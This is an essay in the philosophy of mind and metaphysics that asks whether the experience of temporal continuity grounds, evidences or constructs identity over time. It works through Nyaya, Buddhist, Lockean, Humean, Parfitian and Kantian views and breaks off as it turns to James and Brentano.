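# Can the experience of time ground identity over time?

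## The question and three ways to understand it

A person listens to a violinist hold one note for ten seconds. When the sound stops, she would readily say that the note at the end was the same note she heard at the start, and that she is the same listener who heard it begin. Both are judgements of identity over time, or persistence, which is the identity of something that exists at one time with something that exists at another. Her experience seems to bear on both judgements because she heard the note continue, rather than working out afterwards that separate sounds belonged together, and each moment of listening seemed to pass into the next. Some philosophers hold that this experienced continuity makes the listener, or even the note, the same thing throughout the ten seconds. Others hold that it is only a good reason to believe in the sameness, or only the source of that belief.

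### What "the same" means here

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) uses "qualitative identity" for exact resemblance and "numerical identity" for being one thing and not two. If two violinists play notes that are exactly alike, the notes are qualitatively identical, but there are still two of them. A single note can also change while it lasts. When a violinist lets a note swell, it ends louder than it began but is still one note. The listener's judgements concern numerical identity.

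Now suppose that a second violinist takes over at the fifth second, so smoothly that nobody could hear the change. If a note is the sound of one string under one bow, there are two notes. But the listener's experience is the same as if one violinist had played throughout.

Philosophers often separate identity at a time from identity over time. An example of the first is whether the sound coming from the stage is the same sound that now fills the balcony, and an example of the second is whether the last second of sound belonged to the same note as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that these are two situations in which we count things, not two kinds of identity. Identity over time is therefore transitive, as identity is in general: if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Being heard together is not transitive. Most writers put the specious present,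 the short stretch that seems present all at once, well under ten seconds, so someone listening to a long note may hear each second run into the next without ever hearing the first and the last together. Anyone who wants to ground identity in experience therefore needs a chain of overlapping experiences.

We can ask what has to be true for one listener, and not two in succession, to occupy the seat for ten seconds. Some have long suspected that identity leaves nothing to explain. The philosopher David Lewis called it "utterly simple and unproblematic", since everything is identical with itself and with nothing else. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the question about the listener.

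### Evidence, constitution, construction

On the evidential reading, experienced continuity justifies the listener's judgements, just as matching fingerprints may give a court excellent grounds for concluding that the accused is the burglar. But being the burglar does not consist in having those prints, since he could have lost his fingers after the burglary, and someone else could have had prints just like his.

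On the constitutive reading, experienced continuity makes the judgements true. The listener is one person across the ten seconds because her experience continued without a break. If it had broken off, and nothing else had made her one person throughout, there would have been no single listener.

On the constructive reading, the mind uses its experience of continuity to produce the thing that persists. Herre (2013) defends such a view in *Persistence, Change, and the Integration of Objects and Processes*, as part of an inventory of the most general kinds of entity. He calls continuants, which are things that persist and can change, such as cats and trees, "creations of the mind". On his account, a person feels identical from one time to another, transfers that identity to a series of perceived snapshots, and so arrives at a single lasting object.

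These three claims are easy to confuse, and many combinations of them are consistent. But each could be true while the other two are false.

Suppose that a single bow stroke makes the note one note and that the survival of a single living organism makes the listener one listener. Then how the ten seconds felt plays no part in making either one the same. The note would have been one note in an empty hall, and the listener would have survived dozing off. She still has good reason for her judgements, because in ordinary life the player rarely changes while a note is heard without a break, and the listener changes even more rarely. In this case, only the evidential reading is true. Anticriterialists about persons hold a similar view. They take psychological and physical continuity as evidence of persistence but deny that any informative condition is both necessary and sufficient for it. In recent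 work on material things, Justin Mooney similarly offers criteria for telling when a thing is the same, but none that explain why it is.

The constitutive reading could be true and the evidential one false, though this is harder to see because whatever makes a judgement true looks like the best possible evidence for it. Being H2O makes a liquid water, but people without chemistry could not use that fact to tell water from anything else. Similarly, an unbroken run of experience might make the listener one person even if, at the tenth second, she cannot tell whether the run was unbroken or only seems to have been. She might, for example, have taken a drug that leaves everyone with the impression of an unbroken run, whatever happened. Her judgement would then be true because of the continuity, but the continuity would not support it. The constitutive reading also does not require any mind to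 have constructed her, so a newborn with no idea of itself as lasting could meet the constitutive condition.

Film illustrates the constructive reading on its own. A figure seems to walk across the screen, but the projector shows only stills, and the viewer's mind supplies the single moving figure. If notes and listeners were like that figure, the mind would produce them from its sense of continuity. Nothing would have lasted, so the judgement of sameness would be false, and the experience would be neither evidence for it nor what made it true. Herre uses the comparison with film but does not go this far, because he thinks a real process underlies every material continuant. A constructive theorist who counts the mind's products as real, and judgements about them as true, has moved some way towards the constitutive reading.

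The answer may differ for the note and the listener. Someone might think that experienced continuity makes the listener a single thing over time, but is only evidence that the note is one.

### Holding in virtue of

On the constitutive reading, the phrase "makes true" expresses the relation that metaphysicians call grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) opens with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. A quarrel over pay and benefits caused the strike, but in the circumstances their striking consists in picketing. Similarly, a philosopher who grounds the listener's identity in her experience is claiming that her identity holds in virtue of that experience, not that listening keeps her alive, as oxygen does.

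Picketing is only a partial ground, since the picketers must also work for the company. Experienced continuity might likewise ground identity only together with something else, such as a single functioning brain. That thesis would be weaker, but still constitutive.

Grounding is also more than necessary co-occurrence. Necessarily, Beijing exists if and only if the set whose only member is Beijing exists. Yet the set seems to exist because the city does, and not the other way round. Similarly, even if nobody could survive without an unbroken stream of experience, and no such stream could pass from one person to another, that would not settle whether the listener is one person because her experience is continuous, or whether her experience is continuous because all of it is hers.

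A ground must not presuppose what it grounds. Let C be the fact that the experience is continuous and I the fact that one listener is there throughout. To say that I holds in virtue of C is to explain I by C. If C holds partly in virtue of I, the explanation relies on what it was meant to explain. On the prevailing view grounding is asymmetric, so C and I cannot each ground the other. If one grounds the other only through further facts, the argument also needs grounding to be transitive. I would then help to ground itself, which the prevailing view also rules out. Some philosophers disagree with this view. Naomi Thompson, for example, suggests that the volume and density of an object may ground each other, given its mass. But a defender of experienced continuity who relied on mutual grounding would give up the claim that experience comes first.

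### Enduring, perduring and stages

How a thing persists is a further question, and the answer affects what experience would have to ground. *Persistence and Change* quotes Lewis's 1986 definitions, which use "persist" as the neutral word for existing at various times, somehow or other.

A thing endures if it is wholly present at more than one time. The whole listener hears both the first second and the tenth, and "the listener at the start" describes her as she was then. Hofweber and Velleman (2011), in *How to Endure*, think this definition is incoherent when it is spelled out through temporal parts. They propose instead that a thing endures if its identity is determined at every moment at which it exists. If a listener's identity is determined only by the passage of one moment into the next, it is not determined at any single moment, and she would seem not to endure in their sense.

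A thing perdures if it has different temporal parts at different times, much as a road has different stretches in different counties. On this view, the listener hears the opening of the note by having an early part that hears it. The early and late parts are two things that together make up one listener. Experienced continuity is then an obvious candidate for the relation that binds them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004), most philosophers on either side agree that processes and events have temporal parts. If a note is a process, it has temporal parts even if the listener does not.

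Stage theorists, such as Hawley in *How Things Persist*, accept the same brief parts but think ordinary names and pronouns refer to them. When the listener says "I" at the tenth second, the word refers to a momentary stage. "I heard it begin" is true because an earlier stage heard it begin and stands in the right relation to the present one. Stage theorists usually take that relation to be causal, though one could try to make it experiential.

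One can accept any of these accounts without choosing among the three readings. Someone who believes in temporal parts can say that bodily or causal ties unite them and that experience only indicates this unity. The claim that the listener has temporal parts is distinct from the claim that she persists in virtue of having them.

### Hearing a note last

We have assumed so far that there is an experience of the note lasting. A series of experiences is not enough to produce one. If ten people outside the hall take turns putting an ear to the door for one second each, ten experiences of the note follow one another, but nobody experiences the note as lasting.

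The same can happen within one person. If she hears a tone C and then a tone D in two wholly separate episodes, she has a succession of experiences but not an experience of succession, because she has not heard C give way to D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) explains that an experience of succession requires consciousness to present the tones together, yet as one after the other. Hoerl (2013), in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, recalls Edmund Husserl's objection that if the first tone simply went on echoing in the mind while the second sounded, the listener would hear something like a chord.

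This difference has become a slogan in the literature, usually in William James's wording, but it is less clear than it looks. Hoerl finds three distinct arguments behind the slogan, and *An appearance of succession requires a succession of appearances* separates a strong sense of it from a weak one. Some philosophers deny that anyone directly perceives change or persistence, and they must then explain why it seems so natural to say that we do. The constitutive reading depends on the difference because, as the example of the ten people at the door shows, a mere sequence of experiences does not make one listener. The reading therefore needs the richer kind of continuity.

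### Two objections

One can object that this richer continuity is circular because it already includes the identity it is supposed to explain. A listener asked what was continuous will probably reply that she heard the same note go on, or that each moment of hearing led into another of her own. Both descriptions rely on identity. Her defender can try to describe the experience without it, as phases of hearing that flow into one another, and leave out whose phases they are and what they are phases of. The dispute is then whether continuity described this thinly is enough to ground identity, since in the hidden handover phases of sound also flow into one another, even though there are two notes.

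The charge against the constitutive reading is about explanation, as with C and I above. The charge against the evidential reading is about knowledge, because the experience is poor evidence if, before relying on it, she must already know that one listener had all of it. The charge against the constructive reading is that a mind that makes lasting things out of passing snapshots presumably has to last long enough to make them. Herre himself raises this difficulty against the view that the enduring self is a figment of the imagination, asking whether this imagination already assumes personal identity.

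The subjectivity objection is that how things seem to one mind cannot settle what is the same. In the handover example, the listener, eyes closed, hears one note, while a man in the front row sees the second violinist come in and counts two. If each person's experience settled how many notes there were, there would be exactly one note and also two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint against some theories of material objects, that it would be objectionably anthropocentric to let what exists depend on which concepts thinkers like us happen to have. Herre accepts some loss of objectivity, granting continuants less of it than processes. The objection is much weaker against the evidential reading, since evidence can mislead and still be evidence.

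The listener's own identity is a harder case for the critic, because no one else can observe her experience. But she can still be wrong about herself. If a machine knocked her out for a moment and assembled a perfect duplicate in the next box, both would wake up convinced, for the same reasons, that they had heard the violin, and one of them would be mistaken. A defender of the constitutive reading will answer that her identity is grounded in one phase of experience actually passing into another, which is a fact about her mind that doesn't depend on what she believes.

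Even so, the two judgements she made in the hall are not equally secure. She could hear the note, but it is much less certain that she could notice a listener. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, describes sitting back with closed eyes and finding the taste of old coffee, the sound of a distant engine, drifting afterimages and a hum of bodily sensation, but nothing that presented these experiences as belonging to someone. If the same is true for her, she needs a further argument to get from the continuity of what she heard to the continuity of someone hearing it.

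## Recognition, memory and consciousness: classical India, and Locke to Kant

Philosophers of the Nyaya school, the classical Indian tradition best known for its logic, argued that recognition shows there is a permanent self, distinct from the body and the senses. Suppose that a woman sees a mango, closes her eyes and picks it up, thinking "I am now touching what I saw". Neither sight nor touch alone could reveal that there was only one fruit, because neither sense has access to what the other perceives. Whatever recognised the mango as the same one must have had both experiences, and so must have lasted from the first to the second.

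Kamlashila, a Buddhist opponent, reports a version of the argument from a Nyaya commentary in Jha's translation of the *Tattva Sangraha*. A man called Devadatta has separate cognitions of a colour, a taste, a smell and a touch, and he recalls all of them as "mine". The Nyaya author compares him with several men who have agreed to throw clothes to a dancing girl when she glances at them. Each man has his own cognition, but the cognitions belong together because they concern a single glance. Devadatta's cognitions have different objects, so their unity must come from the one who has them. *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, from the allied Vaisheshika school, adds that we remember objects even after the sense organ has been destroyed. Someone who has gone blind still remembers colours, so the eye cannot be what remembers.

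The Buddhists denied that anything lasts long enough to see the mango and then touch it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy*, the realist schools reacted strongly to the Buddhist doctrines that there is no self and that everything that exists is fleeting. On the Buddhist account, the seeing leaves a trace, which passes from each momentary state to the next, and a later state of touching arises together with a memory of the seeing. Devadatta does not remember what his neighbour saw because his neighbour's states belong to a different causal series. Nyaya philosophers objected that a teacher's thoughts also cause a pupil's, yet the pupil does not remember the teacher's experiences. The Buddhists therefore have to say which causal links make a single series without defining them as the links within one person.

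If the Nyaya argument works, recognition is excellent evidence of a lasting self, but it does not make the self last, because the self must already be there for recognition to happen. That favours the evidential reading and counts against the constitutive one. If the Buddhist reply works, recognition reveals no lasting subject, and the series produces the belief in one. This resembles the version of the constructive reading in which the judgement of sameness is false. Neither side needs experience to be unbroken. The woman could have seen the mango on Monday and picked it up on Friday, with four nights' sleep in between (Indian philosophers also argued about dreamless sleep).

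### Locke on duration and on persons

In the chapter on duration in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke traced the idea of duration to reflection on our own minds, where one idea follows another for as long as we are awake. Noticing this gives us the idea of succession, and the distance between any two of these ideas gives us the idea of duration. As evidence, he pointed out that a man who sleeps soundly perceives no duration, and the moment he fell asleep seems to adjoin the moment he wakes. But once he has the idea of duration, he can apply it to time when he was not thinking, and so he can know that the night lasted eight hours. Our idea of duration therefore comes from experiencing succession, but duration itself does not depend on that experience.

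The chapter on identity, which Locke added to the second edition in 1694, gives experience a larger role. Locke argues that different kinds of things have different conditions for staying the same. A human being, considered as an animal, stays the same through one continued life, which different particles of matter share in as they come and go. A person, by contrast, is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself "in different times and places". It does this by consciousness, so personal identity consists in sameness of consciousness and extends as far back as that consciousness can reach. The thinking substance can change while the person stays the same, just as a man stays the same when he changes his clothes. If someone's consciousness went with her little finger when it was cut off, the finger would be the person. If Socrates awake and Socrates asleep do not share a consciousness,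 they are not the same person, and punishing one for the other's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

This is a constitutive claim, but it does not make personal identity depend on unbroken experience. Locke points out that forgetting interrupts consciousness all the time. Even the best memory loses sight of one part of life while it views another, and in sound sleep we have no thoughts, or none of which we are conscious in the waking way. A later consciousness must instead be able to recall experiences from before the gap. On this view, the listener at the tenth second is the person who heard the note begin because she can recall hearing it begin "with the same consciousness" that she had at first. This would still be true if she had dozed from the third second to the eighth.

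The meaning of "the same consciousness" is unclear here, because hearing the note begin and recalling it later are two events. Locke's critics and most of his later readers have taken him to mean memory.

### Butler's circle and Reid's officer

Butler, in *Of Personal Identity*, a short dissertation of 1736, accepted the evidential reading in a very strong form. Someone who compares two triangles sees that they are alike. Similarly, he thought, someone who compares the consciousness of herself at two moments sees at once that she is one and the same self. Consciousness of the past therefore "ascertains" identity. His complaint was that Locke had taken it to make identity. Applied to the listener, his argument runs as follows:

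1. Suppose that the listener is the person who heard the note begin because she is conscious of having heard it begin.
2. To be conscious of having heard it begin is to know that she herself heard it begin.
3. She can know this only if it is true, and her knowing it does not make it true.
4. So her consciousness presupposes that she is the person who heard the note begin.
5. Nothing can constitute a fact that it presupposes.
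6. So her consciousness does not make her the person who heard the note begin.

John Sergeant had raised a similar objection a few years after Locke's chapter appeared, but Butler's wording made it famous. Butler also objected that if consciousness of the past were necessary for being the same person, a person would have done only what he can remember.

The argument is valid, and its fifth step is the ban on circular grounding that most metaphysicians still accept. The second step is the doubtful one, because it treats consciousness of the past as knowledge about oneself. Remembering that one was in the hall fits that description, but one phase of hearing running into the next may not, since the listener may have no thought about herself at all. Butler's argument is therefore weaker against a constitutive reading that relies on phenomenal continuity, the connection between experiences in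 one stream, than against one that relies on memory. It remains open whether anyone can define a stream without presupposing whose it is. Wiggins (1976), in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, wanted philosophers to "look very critically" at any attempt to show that the condition is irreducibly circular, and to be even more sceptical of the view that experiential memory is no essential part of the concept of a person.

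Butler also argued against some of Locke's followers. They had reasoned that consciousness is successive, so no act of consciousness at one moment is the same as any act at another, and a person constituted by consciousness therefore never lasts for two moments. Butler answered that many perceptions can be perceptions of one thing. A man who looks at a tower twice has two perceptions of one tower, and a man who is conscious of himself twice may likewise be one man. Butler added that on his opponents' view nobody would have any more interest in what happens to him tomorrow than in what happens to a stranger. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the view is false, and the tower example shows only that lasting persons are possible.

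Butler held that a person remains the same in a "strict and philosophical" sense, which requires the same substance, while a tree remains the same only in a loose sense. A witness who swears that one tree has stood in a field for fifty years means that it is the same tree for purposes of property and ordinary life, and he may be right even if none of its original matter remains.

In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Thomas Reid found a different fault in Locke's account. He imagined a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. When the officer takes the standard, he is conscious of having been flogged. The general is conscious of having taken the standard but has entirely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer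 is the same person as the boy. Identity is transitive, so the general is the same person as the boy. But because the general is not conscious of the flogging, Locke's account also implies that he is not the same person as the boy.

The contradiction arises only if identity consists in memory. On the evidential reading, the general has lost one piece of evidence and can make up for it by reading his old diary. On the constructive reading, his belief that he was once that boy can come from inference or his family's stories, since his beliefs about his past need not all come from direct recall.

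In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a well-known reply to Reid's case. He distinguishes direct memory connections from continuity of memory, which consists of overlapping chains of such connections. The general remembers some of what he did yesterday, yesterday he remembered some of what he did the day before, and so on back to the orchard. Parfit adds other direct connections, such as the one between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the one that holds when a person continues to have a belief. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, and it is transitive even though strong connectedness is not.

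The chain of experiences needed for a long note has the same form, with links of seconds instead of days. But the repair changes Locke's view. The general is now the same person as the boy because of a relation that he cannot survey, and he may be unaware that most of its links ever existed.

### Quasi-memory

The repair does not answer Butler's charge of circularity. By definition, it seems, people can remember only their own experiences. If so, every link in a chain of memories presupposes identity. In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), Sydney Shoemaker proposed a wider concept, quasi-memory, that drops this requirement. In Parfit's formulation, someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

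Parfit illustrates quasi-memory with a case in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember a square in Venice and a fork of lightning that struck both a bell tower and the red funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers the lightning and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit argues that Jane should conclude that she has an accurate quasi-memory of how the flash looked to Paul. She knows from the inside what part of his life was like, and she does not have to be Paul to know this.

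That answers the second step of Butler's argument. A defender of Locke can explain identity in terms of overlapping chains of quasi-memory, without first assuming that one person had all the experiences. A few stray links like Jane's are not enough for identity, because the account requires many links over each day.

One can object that Jane seems to remember herself seeing the lightning, so identity is still part of what she remembers. Parfit replies that an apparent memory can present a scene from a first-person point of view without settling whose view it was. If Jane seems to remember shaving "her" beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she will know that the experience was Paul's. With a half-remembered tune, she may have no way of telling whose experience it was. The rest of us automatically believe that our memories are of our own lives, but Parfit thinks this belief can be separated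 from the memories. He seems right about the belief, but it is harder to tell whether an experience could lose every suggestion of ownership and still be like remembering.

The words "the right kind of way" raise a greater difficulty. Nyaya philosophers had asked the Buddhists why a pupil's thoughts do not belong to the teacher's series, and the same question arises here. Parfit separates three answers: the continuity must have its normal cause, any reliable cause will do, or any cause at all will do. The normal cause of memory includes the continued existence of a brain. A theory that requires the normal cause avoids the circle about persons, but it makes personal identity depend partly on the identity of a physical object. If any cause will do, a machine could copy one person's mind into two bodies, and both people would be continuous with the original. They are not identical with each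 other, so they cannot both be the original. Parfit therefore adds that the continuity must not branch. Whether someone survives then depends partly on whether anyone else is continuous with the same original, which she cannot learn from her own experience.

Butler may also have meant that in memory we are directly aware of a lasting subject, over and above any psychological connections. Quasi-memory does not answer this version of his point, but Parfit denies that we have any such awareness. He imagines a machine that scans a man on Earth who has just thought "Snow is falling", and builds a replica of him on Mars. The replica wakes up and thinks "So it must be cold". It seems to him that he has had both thoughts, but he has had only the second. His state of mind is exactly like that of someone who had both, so we cannot tell from the content of such a state that one thinker lasted through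 the two thoughts.

Quasi-memory concerns recall, so using it to answer Butler does not yet defend felt continuity. Parfit discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which a surgeon keeps a prisoner in pain while replacing his memories with Napoleon's. Most people think that the prisoner has every reason to dread the pain at the end, although almost all his psychological continuity will have gone by then. One can object that something does continue, since each moment of pain overlaps with a short-term memory of the last. Parfit removes even this by adding a moment of unconsciousness. That he has to add it shows that felt continuity can remain when almost all psychological continuity has gone.

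### Hume on the easy passage of thought

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, asked how we come to think of anything as the same over time. A single object gives us the idea of unity, and several objects, however alike, give us the idea of number. Identity seems to be neither, yet there is nothing in between. Hume looked for the answer in time, but this made the problem worse at first, because he thought time implies succession, so an unchanging thing is not strictly in time. Boehm and Cruz (2023), in *Time for Hume's Unchanging Objects*, note that he knew this went against the common opinion of philosophers and everyone else.

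For Hume, identity is an object's being invariable and uninterrupted through a supposed variation of time. When a listener hears a violinist hold a perfectly steady note, the note does not change, but the violinist's elbow moves and the listener's thoughts wander. By what Hume calls a fiction of the imagination, the listener imagines that the note shares in these changes, and so comes to think of it as lasting. She can then consider its third and seventh seconds in two ways. If she surveys them together, she has to picture the note twice, which gives her the idea of number. If her thought follows the note from the third second to the seventh without any break or change in it, she gets the idea of unity. She can form the idea of identity because she can take either view.

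The uninterrupted view also misleads us. When we watch an unchanging object, the mind hardly has to do anything, and we scarcely feel the passage from one moment to the next. A series of closely related things produces almost the same feeling, so we take the series for one thing. When Hume shuts his eyes and reopens them, his new perceptions of the furniture in his room are exactly like the old ones, and his thought moves so easily between them that he regards them as the same. But he has also noticed the interruption. We resolve this conflict by supposing that something went on existing while our eyes were shut.

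Hume, in *Of personal identity*, applies the same explanation to things that change. We still call a planet the same after it loses a mountain, while a change of a few inches can make a small body seem different, because the mind responds to the size of a change relative to the whole. Gradual changes disturb us less than sudden ones. A ship whose planks have been replaced still seems the same to us because its parts still serve a common end. We even call a noise the same when it stops and starts again, although Hume says that only its cause is numerically the same. He could easily explain the hidden handover between the violinists. The listener's mind moves through the two notes as smoothly as it would through one, so she hears a single note.

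Hume once sounds like a defender of the constitutive reading, when he writes that it must be "the uninterrupted progress of the thought, which constitutes the imperfect identity" of a changing body. He calls the identity "imperfect" because, strictly speaking, he thinks that adding or removing the smallest part destroys the identity of the whole. The progress of thought explains why we go on ascribing identity, which in these cases is a mistake. This is the constructive reading in its sceptical form. It also limits the evidential reading, because we cannot use a feeling that accompanies both one lasting thing and a series of similar things to distinguish between them.

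Hume argued that we have no real idea of a lasting self. Every real idea has to come from some impression, and an impression of a lasting self would have to stay the same throughout life, which no impression does. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception", he writes, and he never observes anything but the perception. In sound sleep he has no perceptions, and he "may truly be said not to exist". He concludes that a mind is a bundle of perceptions in rapid succession, and that we think of it as one lasting thing for the same reason that we think of the ship as one.

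Madden points out that failing to find an owner of our experiences through this kind of search shows that they have none only if we also assume that experience has no nature hidden from reflection. Still, Hume's failure to find a self damages one version of the evidential reading. If nothing in experience presents a lasting self, experience cannot directly show us that we persist, and Butler's comparison with the triangles is wrong.

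Hume gives memory two roles. By raising images of past perceptions, it fills the mind with perceptions that resemble each other, and so helps to produce the identity that it also discovers. It also gives us the idea of cause and effect, which lets us extend our identity beyond what we remember. Hardly anyone can say what he was thinking on the 11th of March 1719, but nobody concludes that he was a different person that day. Hume avoids Reid's contradiction because he treats the chain of causes and effects as what leads us to believe in one person, and that belief can extend further than memory does.

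But who has the belief? In an Appendix published with Book III in November 1740 (Mattey, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*), Hume admitted that his account had broken down. He wrote that his hopes vanished when he came to explain what unites our successive perceptions in our thought or consciousness. He named two principles that he could neither reconcile nor give up. One is that each of our perceptions exists separately from the others, and the other is that we never observe a real connection between things that exist separately. These principles are consistent with each other, so readers have had to work out what else he thought they conflicted with. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* takes the problem to be that association is too weak to justify his own "true idea" of the mind as a system of perceptions linked by cause and effect.

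Whatever Hume had in mind, the constructive reading faces a related problem. An easy passage from one perception to another can explain the belief in a self only if both perceptions already occur in the same mind. The listener's thought does not pass from her own hearing of the note to her neighbour's. If perceptions are distinct existences with no real connection, it is hard to say what makes her perceptions available to one another, and appealing to the easy passage would assume the unity it was supposed to explain.

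### Kant's elastic balls

Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), examined an argument that starts from consciousness of one's own identity over time, the point on which Butler felt most secure. In this argument, whatever is conscious of its own numerical identity at different times is a person, and the soul is conscious of this, so the soul is a person. Kant called this the third Paralogism (a paralogism is a fallacious syllogism) and thought that the illusion behind it arises from human reason itself.

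Kant agreed that in my own consciousness I will always find myself the same, but he thought this almost trivial. Whenever I am conscious of a time, I am conscious of it as mine, so I could never come across a part of it that belonged to someone else. An outside observer, by contrast, places me in the time of his own experience, along with everything else he perceives. He can grant that the thought "I" accompanies all my representations without inferring that I am something permanent. To find out whether I persist, I would need something to compare myself with, but in self-consciousness I have only myself.

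Kant explains in a footnote how consciousness of identity could be present without identity. When one elastic ball strikes another like it in a straight line, it passes on its whole motion. Suppose that thinking substances could do the same with their states. The first passes its states, and the consciousness of them, to the second, which passes these on to the third along with its own, and so on. The last substance is conscious of all the earlier states as its own, but it was not the same person in all of them. For all the listener can tell from her experience, ten substances might have occupied her seat in turn for a second each, and the last would remember the whole note.

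Locke had already allowed that different substances might share one consciousness, but unlike Kant, he concluded that there would be one person throughout. Kant's case is a counterexample to Locke only if persons are substances, which is what they disagree about. Parfit concludes that if memories can pass from one soul to another, like a baton in a relay race, then nothing in our experience supports the existence of such souls, and we should stop believing in them.

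The case weakens the evidential reading most, but only if the thing that is supposed to last is a soul. We know that violinists rarely change places in the middle of a note because people have watched them, but nobody could watch souls change places. Parfit says of souls with no observable effects that we could not even claim such replacements are unlikely. If the thing that lasts is a human organism, the man in the front row can turn round and see that nobody has left her seat. Kant contrasts the self with matter, whose permanence as appearance can be observed.

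Kant's example is less of a problem for the constitutive reading than it may seem. A defender of the reading can side with Locke and say that if each phase of hearing really passed into the next, there was one listener, however many substances took part. But Kant does not say whether this happened. The second substance might continue the first one's hearing, or it might merely begin with a complete set of apparent memories, as the replica on Mars does. The defender can count the first case as survival and the second as replacement, but she must then explain the difference without appealing to the same substance or the same person.

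Kant gives the constructive reading some support by explaining how an empty thought leads us to believe in a lasting thing. The second edition of 1787 sharpens this diagnosis by distinguishing two claims. That "I" am the same in all my representations follows from analysing the thought "I think", but the identity of a thinking substance through its changes would need judgements based on some intuition of it. However, Kant traces the belief in a lasting thing to the form of self-consciousness and not to a feeling of flow. He also remarks that personality need not cease when its activity is interrupted, provided that a lasting subject could resume it. That makes the possibility of consciousness sufficient, so an unbroken stream would not be necessary even if there were such a subject.

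### What awareness of time order requires

Kant also argued in the opposite direction, from awareness of time to something that lasts. In the First Analogy, a section of the *Critique*, he begins from the fact that we always perceive things successively. Someone who looks over a house sees the roof and then the basement, and someone who watches a ship drift downstream sees it first higher up and then lower down. Yet the parts of the house exist together, while the positions of the ship follow one another. We cannot tell from the sequence of perceptions alone whether the things we perceive are simultaneous or successive, and we cannot look at time itself to check. Kant concludes that something in what we perceive has to represent time for us by remaining while other things change. Without it, he says, existence would be "always vanishing and recommencing", and would never have the magnitude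 that we call duration.

This permanent thing is substance, and all change is change in its states. Kant tells of a philosopher who, when asked how much smoke weighs, said to subtract the weight of the ashes from the weight of the wood. The philosopher took for granted that no matter disappears in a fire.

According to a classic objection, Kant confuses two claims. His argument might show that at every time some substance or other exists, but it does not follow that a single substance exists at every time. A series of temporary substances that overlap in time would satisfy the first claim but not the second. Landy, in *A Rebuttal to a Classic Objection to Kant's Argument*, finds an answer in Kant's text. Kant says that if substances could begin and cease in this way, appearances would relate to two different times, with existence flowing in two parallel streams, which is absurd because there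 is only one time.

This does not obviously follow. If one clock starts while another is still running, we can date the hours of the second by those of the first, and the overlap seems to give us a single time. Kant would say that the unity of time depends on the identity of what underlies it, but that is close to the claim in dispute. Anyone who grounds identity in a chain of overlapping experiences relies on the same idea as this objection, that overlap can take the place of a single thing that lasts throughout.

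In the second edition Kant added the Refutation of Idealism, which applies the argument to the mind's own history. I am conscious of my existence as determined in time, for instance of having heard the note begin before I heard it end. Determining this presupposes something permanent in perception. This cannot be something in me, since my own existence in time can be determined only by means of it. So it must be a thing outside me, not merely my representation of one. The thought "I" cannot be this permanent thing, because it is not a perception of anything. We judge time by motion relative to something fixed, as when we follow the sun across the sky, and Kant says that matter is the only permanent thing we can rely on. He allows that a particular outer experience may be a dream or a delusion, but claims that inner experience in general is possible only through outer experience in general.

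This argument seems to show that experienced succession needs something that persists, but what persists is the hall, the floor, or the matter they are made of, rather than the listener. Hearing one phase of the note after another may require a lasting world without requiring a lasting soul, so the argument doesn't restore what the Paralogism took away. The Nyaya philosophers asked for a single subject to bring the seeing and the touching together, and Kant does think that all my representations must belong to one self-consciousness. But he denies that I can learn from this unity what kind of thing I am, or whether I last.

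The argument counts against the constitutive reading, but only to a limited extent. If awareness of time order depends on the persistence of some thing, then grounding that thing's persistence in the awareness would be circular. But experience might still ground the identity of the note, the cat and the listener, so long as it does not ground the identity of the matter around them. Kant is also concerned with knowing what came before what. A defender of the constitutive reading can say that the passage of one phase of hearing into the next is more primitive than such knowledge, and that a newborn could have it without being able to date anything. She can also ask why it would not be enough for us to take something to be permanent, whether or not it is. Kant denies that a mere representation is enough, but his proof relies on the claim that nothing in me could be the permanent thing, and the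 defender will want an argument for that.

Someone may need a stable world to notice that a note went on, but her hearing it go on may still be good evidence that it did. This dependence therefore gives little reason to reject the evidential reading.

Kant's argument counts most against Hume's version of the constructive reading. Hume begins with a succession of perceptions and explains how the mind makes lasting things out of it. If Kant is right, a mind that had only the succession could not tell a lasting house from a passing ship, or even place its own perceptions in order. It would need the idea of something lasting before it could have the experience from which Hume derives that idea. Kant still holds that the mind contributes permanence, which he describes as the way in which we represent to ourselves the existence of things in appearance. But he treats permanence as a condition of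 experiencing time, rather than something the mind assembles afterwards from a feeling that one moment has passed smoothly into another.

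## Duration and succession described: James, Bergson, Brentano and Husserl, 1874 to 1928

Hume and Kant began with perceptions that follow one another and asked how we get from these to things that last. Late in the nineteenth century, several writers asked the prior question of how anyone can be aware that one thing follows another.

Suppose the violinist now plays three notes, do, re and mi, and the listener hears a rising tune. It is natural to think that she can hear only what is sounding now, and that the present, strictly speaking, has no length. While re is sounding, do is over and mi has not begun. She hears at most one note at any instant, so there seems to be no time at which she hears the tune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers sometimes call this the paradox of temporal awareness. Reid accepted its conclusion. He thought that, strictly speaking,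 nobody perceives succession or motion by the senses alone. We know of them with the help of memory, though he saw no harm in saying loosely that we saw something move.

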